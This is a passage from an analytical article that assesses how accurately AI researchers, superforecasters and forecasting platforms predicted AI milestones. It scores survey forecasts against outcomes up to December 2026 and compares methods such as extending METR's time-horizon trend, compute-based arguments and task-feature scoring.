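The errors add up to 6.80 across 32 tasks, for an average score of 0.21. When Levermore randomly shuffled the dates among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas of AI would progress fastest.

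That comparison makes them look better than it should, because he shuffled only once and happened to get a worse score than average. The average over all possible shuffles of his rounded figures is 0.27. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers. Machines met four of the eight tasks the researchers had given at least an even chance, and six of the other 24. Machines therefore met the tasks rated likelier more often, but about one random shuffle in five would do at least as well as the researchers did.

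The researchers were better at predicting the overall timing than at predicting which tasks machines would master. Making every predicted wait 1.5 times as long would have worsened their score to about 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29.

Some of the verdicts are debatable. Levermore judged that no program had yet written a high-school history essay that would earn high marks. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of his post, he said that GPT-4 probably met the standard, but he didn't change the score. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's June 2023 article, counted the history essay as achieved in 2023, the year the researchers had predicted. By his count, they predicted six tasks too early and six too late, and only one task, the video game Angry Birds, was still unachieved after the date by which they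 were 90% sure it would be done.

### Predicting what had already happened

The 2022 respondents did much worse. Alexander compared their dates with the years in which, by his judgement, machines first managed each task.

| Task | First managed | 2016 prediction | 2022 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020 | 2025 |
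| Write simple Python programs | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Answer factual questions better than an expert with the web | 2022 | 2021 | 2026 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Explain a program's moves in a game | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |

The first three tasks in the table had been achieved before the 2022 survey began. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task machines could already do, and so doubted their own knowledge. To test this explanation, Alexander looked at five tasks, including the last three in the table, that ChatGPT first accomplished a few months after the survey closed, according to the judges he relied on. Respondents thought these tasks were between four and ten years away. The error is even clearer under the survey's definition, because a task that a lab would accomplish within months was already feasible.

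Machines mastered nine tasks earlier than the 2022 respondents predicted, and none on time or later. For eight of the nine, the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so soon. Alexander puts the correlation between the order they predicted and the actual order at only 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the method. They expected machines to master Angry Birds first, and the 2016 respondents had placed it close to first, but machines still hadn't mastered it by June 2023.

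### Whether people give the same distance every year

Alexander's explanation is that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, and would choose the same number in any year. If machines master a task in 2022, a forecast of "six years" looks prescient if it was made in 2016 and foolish if it was made in 2022, although the reasoning was the same.

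Researchers predicted that several tasks were about as many years away in 2022 as they had in 2016. In both surveys, they thought a robot would beat the fastest runners over 5 km in ten years and that machines would sort very long lists in five. Their estimate for folding laundry went from five and a half years to five. Across all 32 tasks, the median predicted date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, which Alexander describes as halfway between a fixed date and a fixed number of years away.

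But it can be reasonable to keep predicting that a milestone is the same number of years away. If machines have a 10% chance each year of first mastering a task, the median wait is about six and a half years, and it remains so every year until they succeed. A sensible forecaster would also postpone a date that had passed without success, as the 2020 date for Angry Birds had. The mistake was to predict such waits for tasks that machines had already done or were about to do.

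The explanation also fails for the largest changes. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers brought forward their predicted dates for machines to prove publishable theorems by 29 years and to master the Putnam mathematics contest by 24 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that even before ChatGPT, a 2019 survey of 296 researchers put the date for a machine-written bestselling novel at 2034, 25 years earlier than the same team's 2016 survey had.

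The 2023 round is a better test because it followed ChatGPT's release. If respondents had given the same number of years until each milestone as in the previous round, the predicted dates would have moved about 1.2 years later. Instead they moved 1.0 year earlier on average, with 21 of the 32 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. Researchers therefore did change their forecasts in response to what they saw, at least when it was as conspicuous as ChatGPT. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the first survey, in 2016, 15 still had later predicted dates.

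Other answers suggest that few respondents had a worked-out view. In 2016, they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but at every occupation only within 122 years, although occupations are made up of tasks. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected the task milestone in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor citations predicted their answers. Alexander's account seems right for typical tasks, where respondents had little evidence to use and twelve minutes to finish the survey.

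### Eight tasks in December 2026

Most of the 2016 dates have now passed, and machines have reached several milestones since Levermore and Alexander wrote.

| Task | 2016 date | 2022 date | Status in December 2026 | Compared with the 2016 date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam contestants | 2051 | 2027 | Met | About 25 years early |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | Met for proving, disputable for choosing what to prove | About 40 years early |
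| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | Very probably met | On time |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021 | 2027 | Not shown | About five years overdue |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Unmet in June 2023, unclear since | At least three years late |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2021 | 2025 | Unmet in June 2023, unclear since | At least two years late |
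| Compose a Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | Unmet in June 2023, unclear since | Undecided |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | Very probably unmet | Overdue |

Several of these verdicts depend on wording that short summaries omit. *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (AI Impacts, 2016) gives the full wording.

The Putnam task was to match the best human entrants, with no mention of a time limit. AxiomProver solved all 12 problems from the December 2025 contest, which would outscore the best student, but it took longer than students are allowed, so a strict judge could call the task unmet. However, the question was whether a lab could do it if it tried, and given the mathematical results of 2026, at least one very probably could.

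The theorem task has two parts. A machine must routinely prove theorems fit for today's top journals, without help, and must also come up with the theorems. In October 2026, OpenAI's model settled hundreds of open problems, which seems enough for the first part, although it failed on most of the problems it received. But people had posed those problems, so the result doesn't count towards the second part. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. The theorem is much harder than the task requires, but a person was involved and the statement was not new. Alexander's shorter version of the task requires only new proofs of journal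 difficulty, which machines have clearly produced.

In the Beijing half-marathon of April 2026, a robot kept up a pace faster than the human record for 5 km. The 5 km race therefore counts as feasible, even if nobody has staged one. The 2016 prediction for this milestone was the most accurate of that year's eight, though the combined answers to both kinds of question gave a date nearer 2028. The 2022 respondents predicted a date six years too late.

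The laundry task sets a lower standard than Alexander's summary suggests, because the robot has to match the quality and speed of the median clothing-shop employee, not the best human folder. In the clearest comparison with a person, the robot folded only towels and was slower. A timed contest against shop staff could quickly show whether a robot meets the standard, and the result might be close.

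AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of StarCraft II players in 2019, but it did not meet the survey's criteria for the task, which were to win at least half its games against the best players while seeing only a video of the screen. It had not been shown to beat the best players, and it received data about the units in view instead of video.

A missing result is hard to interpret, as with Angry Birds. To meet this milestone, a program must beat the best human players on levels it has never seen. Since 2020 the large labs have put most of their effort into language models, and few would gain much from winning at a phone game. If one of them could have built a winning program within a year, the task was feasible and the prediction was better than it looks. The same doubt applies to StarCraft.

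The song task is ambiguous in a different way. The system must produce a complete recording good enough to reach the Top 40, but a good song might not chart without a famous singer or a marketing budget, and one that charts might owe its success to the people who chose and promoted it.

Lego is a clearer case, because a robot with general-purpose hardware must be able to build any set from its instructions, not just one particular set. Robots still struggle to handle varied objects, and small interlocking bricks leave little room for error.

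### Which tasks came early and which late

By early 2023, Levermore had noticed that AI was ahead of predictions in writing text and code, and behind them in playing games and in robotics. Later results mostly extend this pattern, and AI has also beaten the predictions in mathematics. The dates researchers predicted were about five years too late for simple programming and four for open-ended questions, but 25 to 40 years too late for mathematics. The tasks that AI achieved later than predicted involve video games or handling objects. Running, which involves no handling, is the only robotics task that did not come late.

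The researchers of 2016 seem to have judged difficulty partly by how few people can do something. Their three latest dates were for publishable theorems, a bestselling novel and the Putnam, which very few people manage. Laundry and Angry Birds, which almost anyone can attempt, were among the earliest. This would be a reasonable guide among similar tasks, where what is harder for people tends to be harder for machines, but it works badly for comparing tasks as different as mathematics and folding shirts.

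Predictions were still going wrong in 2023. Grace and colleagues note that survey respondents that year expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. AI solved such a problem within three years. Every respondent had seen ChatGPT, so ignorance of language models doesn't explain the error.

### Forecasters with a track record

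People trained in forecasting might predict milestones better than AI researchers, who have no particular training in it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential* compares their forecasts with 38 outcomes known by 2025, four of which concerned AI performance.

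| Outcome | Chance given by domain experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Across the full set of 38 questions, which included subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still showed no advantage over the rule. The superforecasters' caution probably made them more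 accurate on questions where little changed and less accurate on AI.

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, has a longer record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no Metaculus questions, 56 of them about AI. It compares the site's forecasts with a formula that estimates an event's chance only from how often it has happened before. The site beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on AI questions. So its AI forecasts contained information beyond past frequency, though less than its forecasts in general. The AI questions may also have been harder.

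Most of those questions concerned events a few months away, such as whether Google would release a certain product. The site's users changed their minds drastically on a more distant question, about when an AI would be able to pass a school-leaving exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. They first predicted 2055, then moved the date to 2033 after GPT-3 came out in 2020. They later added about 15 years for no clear reason, and moved the date earlier again in April 2022 after Google described a larger language model. That announcement should have changed little, since most experts already expected larger models to do better. In 2023 the site's median forecast for a more demanding definition of general AI was 2039, and in 2025 it was 2031, according to Grace and colleagues.

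### One year ahead

Forecasters do better when they predict year-end benchmark scores. In a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, 421 people predicted the values of several measures at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
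| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high, so the forecasters had no consistent bias. RE-Bench comes closest to a milestone, because a score of 1 marks the level set by human experts. The median forecaster expected machines to pass that level during 2025, and they did, although the final score covers only five of the seven tasks.

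Many of the forecasters had the advantage of knowing that scores had already jumped, because OpenAI announced while the survey was open that o3 had scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. They were also an unusual group. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this predicted the benchmark scores no better than those who didn't, which suggests that expecting rapid progress in the long run neither helps nor hurts forecasts for a single year.

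The forecasters did worse on the effects of AI outside the tests. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap arose because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that applying the more optimistic respondents' threefold growth to the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

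### Forecasts overtaken within months

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, who answer new questions about once a month. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

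The jump was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. The previous best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Two more successes or failures would change the score by 13 percentage points. The forecast was still far too cautious, since the question will resolve at 33% or higher whatever later models do.

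In April and May 2026 the panel predicted a stricter version of METR's time horizon, which requires 80% success on software tasks instead of 50%. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the public expected 3 hours. On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That result was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the experts'.

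These cases partly reflect how early a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong. If the panel predicts 33% for 2030 and a model reaches 33% in 2025, the error is clear at once, but nobody can be sure a forecast is too high until 2030. The first results from any long-range panel will therefore make forecasters look too cautious, even if their errors are evenly balanced. The AI Digest survey avoided this problem because all its questions ended on the same date, and its benchmark errors went in both directions.

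*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. The experts were right to think a solution more likely than not, but if they had spread their 60% evenly over the 15 years, they would have given each year a chance of only 4%.

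## Ways of forecasting the next milestones

Most people in these surveys gave dates without explaining how they reached them, so it is hard to tell where their reasoning went wrong. Three methods are easier to check: extending a trend, working out what a task requires, and comparing the task's features with those of tasks machines have already learned.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

The best-known trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the time skilled people need for each task.

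METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. A task that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a working month, is 5.9 times as long as the current horizon. Reaching it requires about 2.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take a little over nine months.

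This forecast depends on the rate staying the same, and the rate has changed before. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and found a doubling time of 196.5 days for the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023.

| Doubling time | Basis | Wait for 160 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | November 2026 report | 9 months | August 2027 |
| 4.3 months | Since 2023 | 11 months | October 2027 |
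| 6.5 months | Whole record | 17 months | April 2028 |

A forecast can go wrong quickly if it assumes the wrong rate of progress. In January, when the record time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by December. Two more doublings would have given 20 hours, and Cotra raised that to allow for a faster recent rate. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The November estimate of 27 hours was fairly close to Cotra's forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

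The calculation is also based on success in only half of all attempts. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. A model with even odds at 27 hours would have odds of 2 to 1 at 13.5 hours and 4 to 1, or 80%, at 6.75 hours. Reaching 80% on the 160-hour task would then take two more doublings, or seven months, after models reach 50%. Reaching 99% would take 6.6 doublings, or almost two years, from that same point.

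People fail at long tasks too, so a model's time horizon doesn't show whether it has surpassed them. Kinniment and colleagues compared models directly with the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, and found that the models usually match or beat them. If only 40% of skilled people could finish the 160-hour task, a model that finished it half the time would already have surpassed them, and the trend would give too late a date for the milestone.

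Another weak point is that the human times for the newest tasks are mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for uncertain times and for people who failed, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That error would cancel out if the same kind of people had also timed the 160-hour task, but if the 160 hours were a guess, it could move the forecast date by more than four months in either direction.

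Some doublings of the time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth while horizons were in that range, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already about an hour.

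### The same trend on other work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less detailed data to look for similar trends outside software, including in self-driving and computer use. For computer use that relies on seeing the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures but grew at about the same rate, doubling roughly twice a year, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). If that ratio still held, a model with a 27-hour horizon on METR's main measure would manage only 16 to 40 minutes of such work, which would put computer use about three years behind.

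Growth rates seem to vary less between kinds of task than the horizons themselves do. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which covers a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 38 hours, three times METR's figure, but finds a fairly similar doubling time of 4.8 months. A language model estimated how long the tasks would take people, so the difference in horizons may come partly from those estimates.

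The gap is also large inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers agents working on tasks from the company's own researchers. The agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). If only length mattered, a model with a 27-hour horizon should finish far more than half of them. The kind of task also mattered a great deal, since agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

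Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares two estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. On real work, he gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart for the same models are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that the real-work figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR-based estimates implied.

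Naam himself lists the objection that employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done. If a fifth of requests were impossible whatever their length, a model would have to complete all the others to reach 80%, so its 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable it was. Naam's comparison is good evidence that METR's hours don't translate into hours of ordinary work, but weaker evidence that progress is slow.

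### What a task requires

A forecaster can't extend a trend that hasn't started. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating trends works well for tasks machines can already do to some extent but fails for tasks they can't do at all. A score near zero is little help in predicting when it will rise. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when the AI Digest survey opened, and it reached 40% in about a year, although at two points a year that would have taken 19 years.

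Erdil's main examples come from economists' attempts to predict which work AI would take over. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on programmers' ability to write suitable rules. Neural networks then learned many tasks for which nobody could write the rules. Most of the successes between 2012 and 2019 came from supervised learning, so other economists began to describe AI systems as "prediction machines" and expected predictions to become cheaper. Soon afterwards, language models were writing essays and programs. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which listed what AI could and couldn't do, didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

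Erdil sees the same weakness in Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's effect on the US economy. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models seemed able to affect. He assumes that automating 23% of that would be profitable, which leaves 4.6% of all work. If costs on those tasks fall by about 15%, total output rises by less than 1% in ten years. Erdil accepts this calculation for slightly better versions of the language models of 2024, but expects machines to learn many tasks outside the original 20%.

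Erdil's alternative starts from the brain, which proves that certain resources are enough for any mental task people can do.

| Resource | Amount that is enough | Available to machines in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing while doing the task | 10¹⁵ operations per second | Yes |
| Computing while learning it | 10²⁴ operations | Yes |
| Data | What a person takes in while learning | For most tasks |
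| A learning method as good as the brain's | A program under 100 megabytes, found with less than 10⁴⁵ operations | No |

The figures for a brain's computation, per second and over 30 years of life, are in the middle of the ranges in Erdil's article on Moravec's paradox. The limit on the program's size again comes from the human genome. The figure of 10⁴⁵ operations comes from a physical limit on how much useful computation evolution could have done.

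To turn this into a forecast, Erdil assumes that finding the method could take any amount of computing between what people have already used, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, and that each of the 15 tenfold increases in that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of them, which gives a 20% chance. Starting from 10²⁶, Erdil's lowest estimate of past use, it would cover three of 19, or 16%. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, but argues that the real chance of human-level AI by 2030 is well above 10%, because a worse method with more computing might also be enough.

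These numbers are useful mainly as a reply to anyone who thinks human-level AI must be very far off. The even spread across 15 steps is a convenient assumption without evidence, and a different spread would change the result. Also, although the brain's resources are enough for a task, a machine can succeed with fewer. The drone racer Swift beat champion pilots after about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations of training, roughly one 20-millionth of Erdil's figure for a human lifetime.

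The calculation can't put tasks in order either, because machines already have enough computing power for nearly all of them. To order them, Erdil again relies on Moravec's paradox, which implies that scientific work should be automated early. The economists whose ratings Acemoglu used, however, treated a need for scientific skill as protection against automation.

### Scoring a task by its features

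Frey and Osborne also thought that computers would do best where success was easy to measure. That part of their prediction has held up, but for a different reason. Erdil points out that a clear measure of success makes it easier to improve a model by reinforcement learning.

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei made this into a rule he called the "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the results are to verify. Wei listed five conditions that make verification easy: people agree on what a good answer is, each check is quick, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely reflects the quality of the answer, and it shows which of two answers is better. Preparation can make checking easier, as when a teacher writes an answer key before marking a hundred exams.

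"Proportional" is meant loosely here, since there is no unit for ease of checking. The evidence fits the general idea. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. But developers had also focused on those subjects, so it's hard to know how much of the speedup came from easy checking and how much from the extra effort.

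METR's November tests included tasks whose results are hard to check. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are therefore improving at such work, and they have already surpassed experts at persuasion. The rule is therefore a safer guide to how fast machines will learn a task than to whether they can learn it.

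Machines have also benefited from plentiful data, a simulation where mistakes do no harm, and fixed rules. A forecaster can look for these features in three tasks at which machines haven't yet been shown to surpass people.

| Feature | Beating the world's best table tennis players | Doing the laundry in an unfamiliar home | Choosing the better research proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap checking | Yes, the score | Partly, someone has to look | No, results may take years |
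| Plentiful data | Yes, from simulation | Partly, recordings are slow to make | Partly, many papers but few known outcomes |
| Safe simulation | Yes | Partly, poor for cloth | No |
| Fixed rules | Yes | No | No |

Table tennis ranks first on all four criteria. Laundry ranks above research proposals on ease of checking and simulation, but data and fixed rules don't clearly separate the two. If a "yes" counts as one and a "partly" as a half, with equal weights as in Dawes's formulas, table tennis scores 4, laundry 1.5 and research proposals 0.5. The scores are one person's judgement, and they give an order but no dates. A forecaster who thinks that published papers are good training for choosing between proposals would give research proposals a higher score.

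Erdil's reasoning instead suggests that machines will learn to judge research before they learn to handle clothes, because judging research is abstract and recent in evolutionary terms. Trends can't settle the disagreement yet, because the record for laundry covers mostly folding and newer models did no better than older ones at choosing between AI safety proposals. If robots can do a household's laundry while models still choose research badly, that will be evidence for the verifier's law and against Erdil's reasoning.

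The list of features may be biased by hindsight, because people drew it up after seeing which tasks machines had learned. Driving would have scored badly on fixed rules and only moderately on simulation, but self-driving cars became safer than typical drivers in the areas where they operate.

### Passing a test and doing the job

A correct forecast about a test can still be misleading about the work the test represents. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, was an expensive attempt to avoid this problem. Experienced professionals from dozens of occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief. Others in the same occupation then compared a model's result with a person's without knowing which was which.

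According to Epoch AI's February article, GPT-5.2 matched the professionals on GDPval soon after the benchmark came out, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, but AI's effect on the economy remained small. Epoch AI attributes this to the need for tests that run quickly and automatically, which limits them to tidy tasks with a clear end. That explanation only partly fits GDPval, because its tasks were tidy but people judged the results. Models received everything they needed at the start, whereas employees often have to find out what a client wants. GPT-5.2 had also been available for only about two months, too soon for much economic effect to appear even if the test had been perfect.

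The article's own experiment is more informative. Its author gave AI agents three tasks from the job at Epoch AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and estimated when an agent would produce a usable result for each.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | Worked, but with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
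| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but easier to rewrite than to fix | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article to two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

METR's trends informed two of these forecasts. The website would take a person several days, and the author expected a horizon of about one day by December. Copying the article takes a person about two hours, which was far beyond the horizons for visual computer use at the time. Those horizons were growing about as fast as METR's main figures, so the author expected rapid progress if the trend held. No trend seemed to apply to writing articles, so that estimate was a guess. The author found writing easier than building the website but expected machines to take longer to learn it, partly because good writing is hard to measure.

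In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two named in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index of capabilities. This result fits the low chances given in February, though other organisations may have different standards.

A machine that could do all three tasks still wouldn't replace the author, whose job would shift to the remaining work. For example, Epoch AI staff write questions before podcasts. If a model wrote better questions, the staff would put more effort into understanding the answers and asking good follow-ups. The author therefore thinks people will usually expect automation too soon if they reduce a job to one task and forecast when AI will do that task.

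### Milestones that a trick can't meet

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by choosing better milestones. In a Second Thoughts article, Steve Newman proposed four criteria. A milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate, reflect a real effect on the economy or society, measure the ability forecasters care about rather than a convenient substitute, and rule out degenerate solutions, which satisfy the milestone's wording without showing the ability it is meant to measure.

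Newman's example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a simple program called Racter. It could count as the first published fiction by a machine. One passage describes a skipping jackal watching an aloof crow and asks whether the jackal will eat it. The book attracted interest because a computer had written it, and hardly anyone would have published it otherwise.

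For new theorems and scientific discoveries, Newman would therefore exclude results published only because a machine produced them, flukes, and results from programs built for one narrow purpose. He would also wait for several results in different fields. OpenAI's hundreds of solutions to open problems easily avoid the first two exclusions, but they all come from mathematics and theoretical computer science.

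Milestones based on real work are hard to measure because AI changes the work. Newman considered measuring what share of the open requests for fixes and improvements in public software projects an AI could complete. Suppose a project has 1,000 open requests and a new model can complete 300 of them. Once people have used it to complete those 300, the same model's score will fall from 30% to zero, because it can't complete any of the remaining 700. Counting how many completed requests AI had handled without help would avoid this, but the count would depend on how much people use AI as well as on what it can do.

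Newman thought only two of his suggestions met all four criteria: doing extremely well in the Putnam mathematics contest and doing the laundry in a random house. The Putnam is a doubtful choice because it is an exam with no direct economic effect. Still, it gave some warning, as AxiomProver solved all 12 problems in December 2025 and AI settled hundreds of open problems the following October.

The robot must do the laundry in a house that neither it nor its developers have seen before, with only the help a house-sitter would get, such as a short talk with the owner about where things are. It must also succeed consistently in several houses. Newman didn't set a number, but requiring success in at least 19 of 20 houses would make it hard to pass by luck. A robot that could do the laundry in 70% of houses would have less than a 1% chance of passing, compared with 74% for one that could do it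 in 95%.
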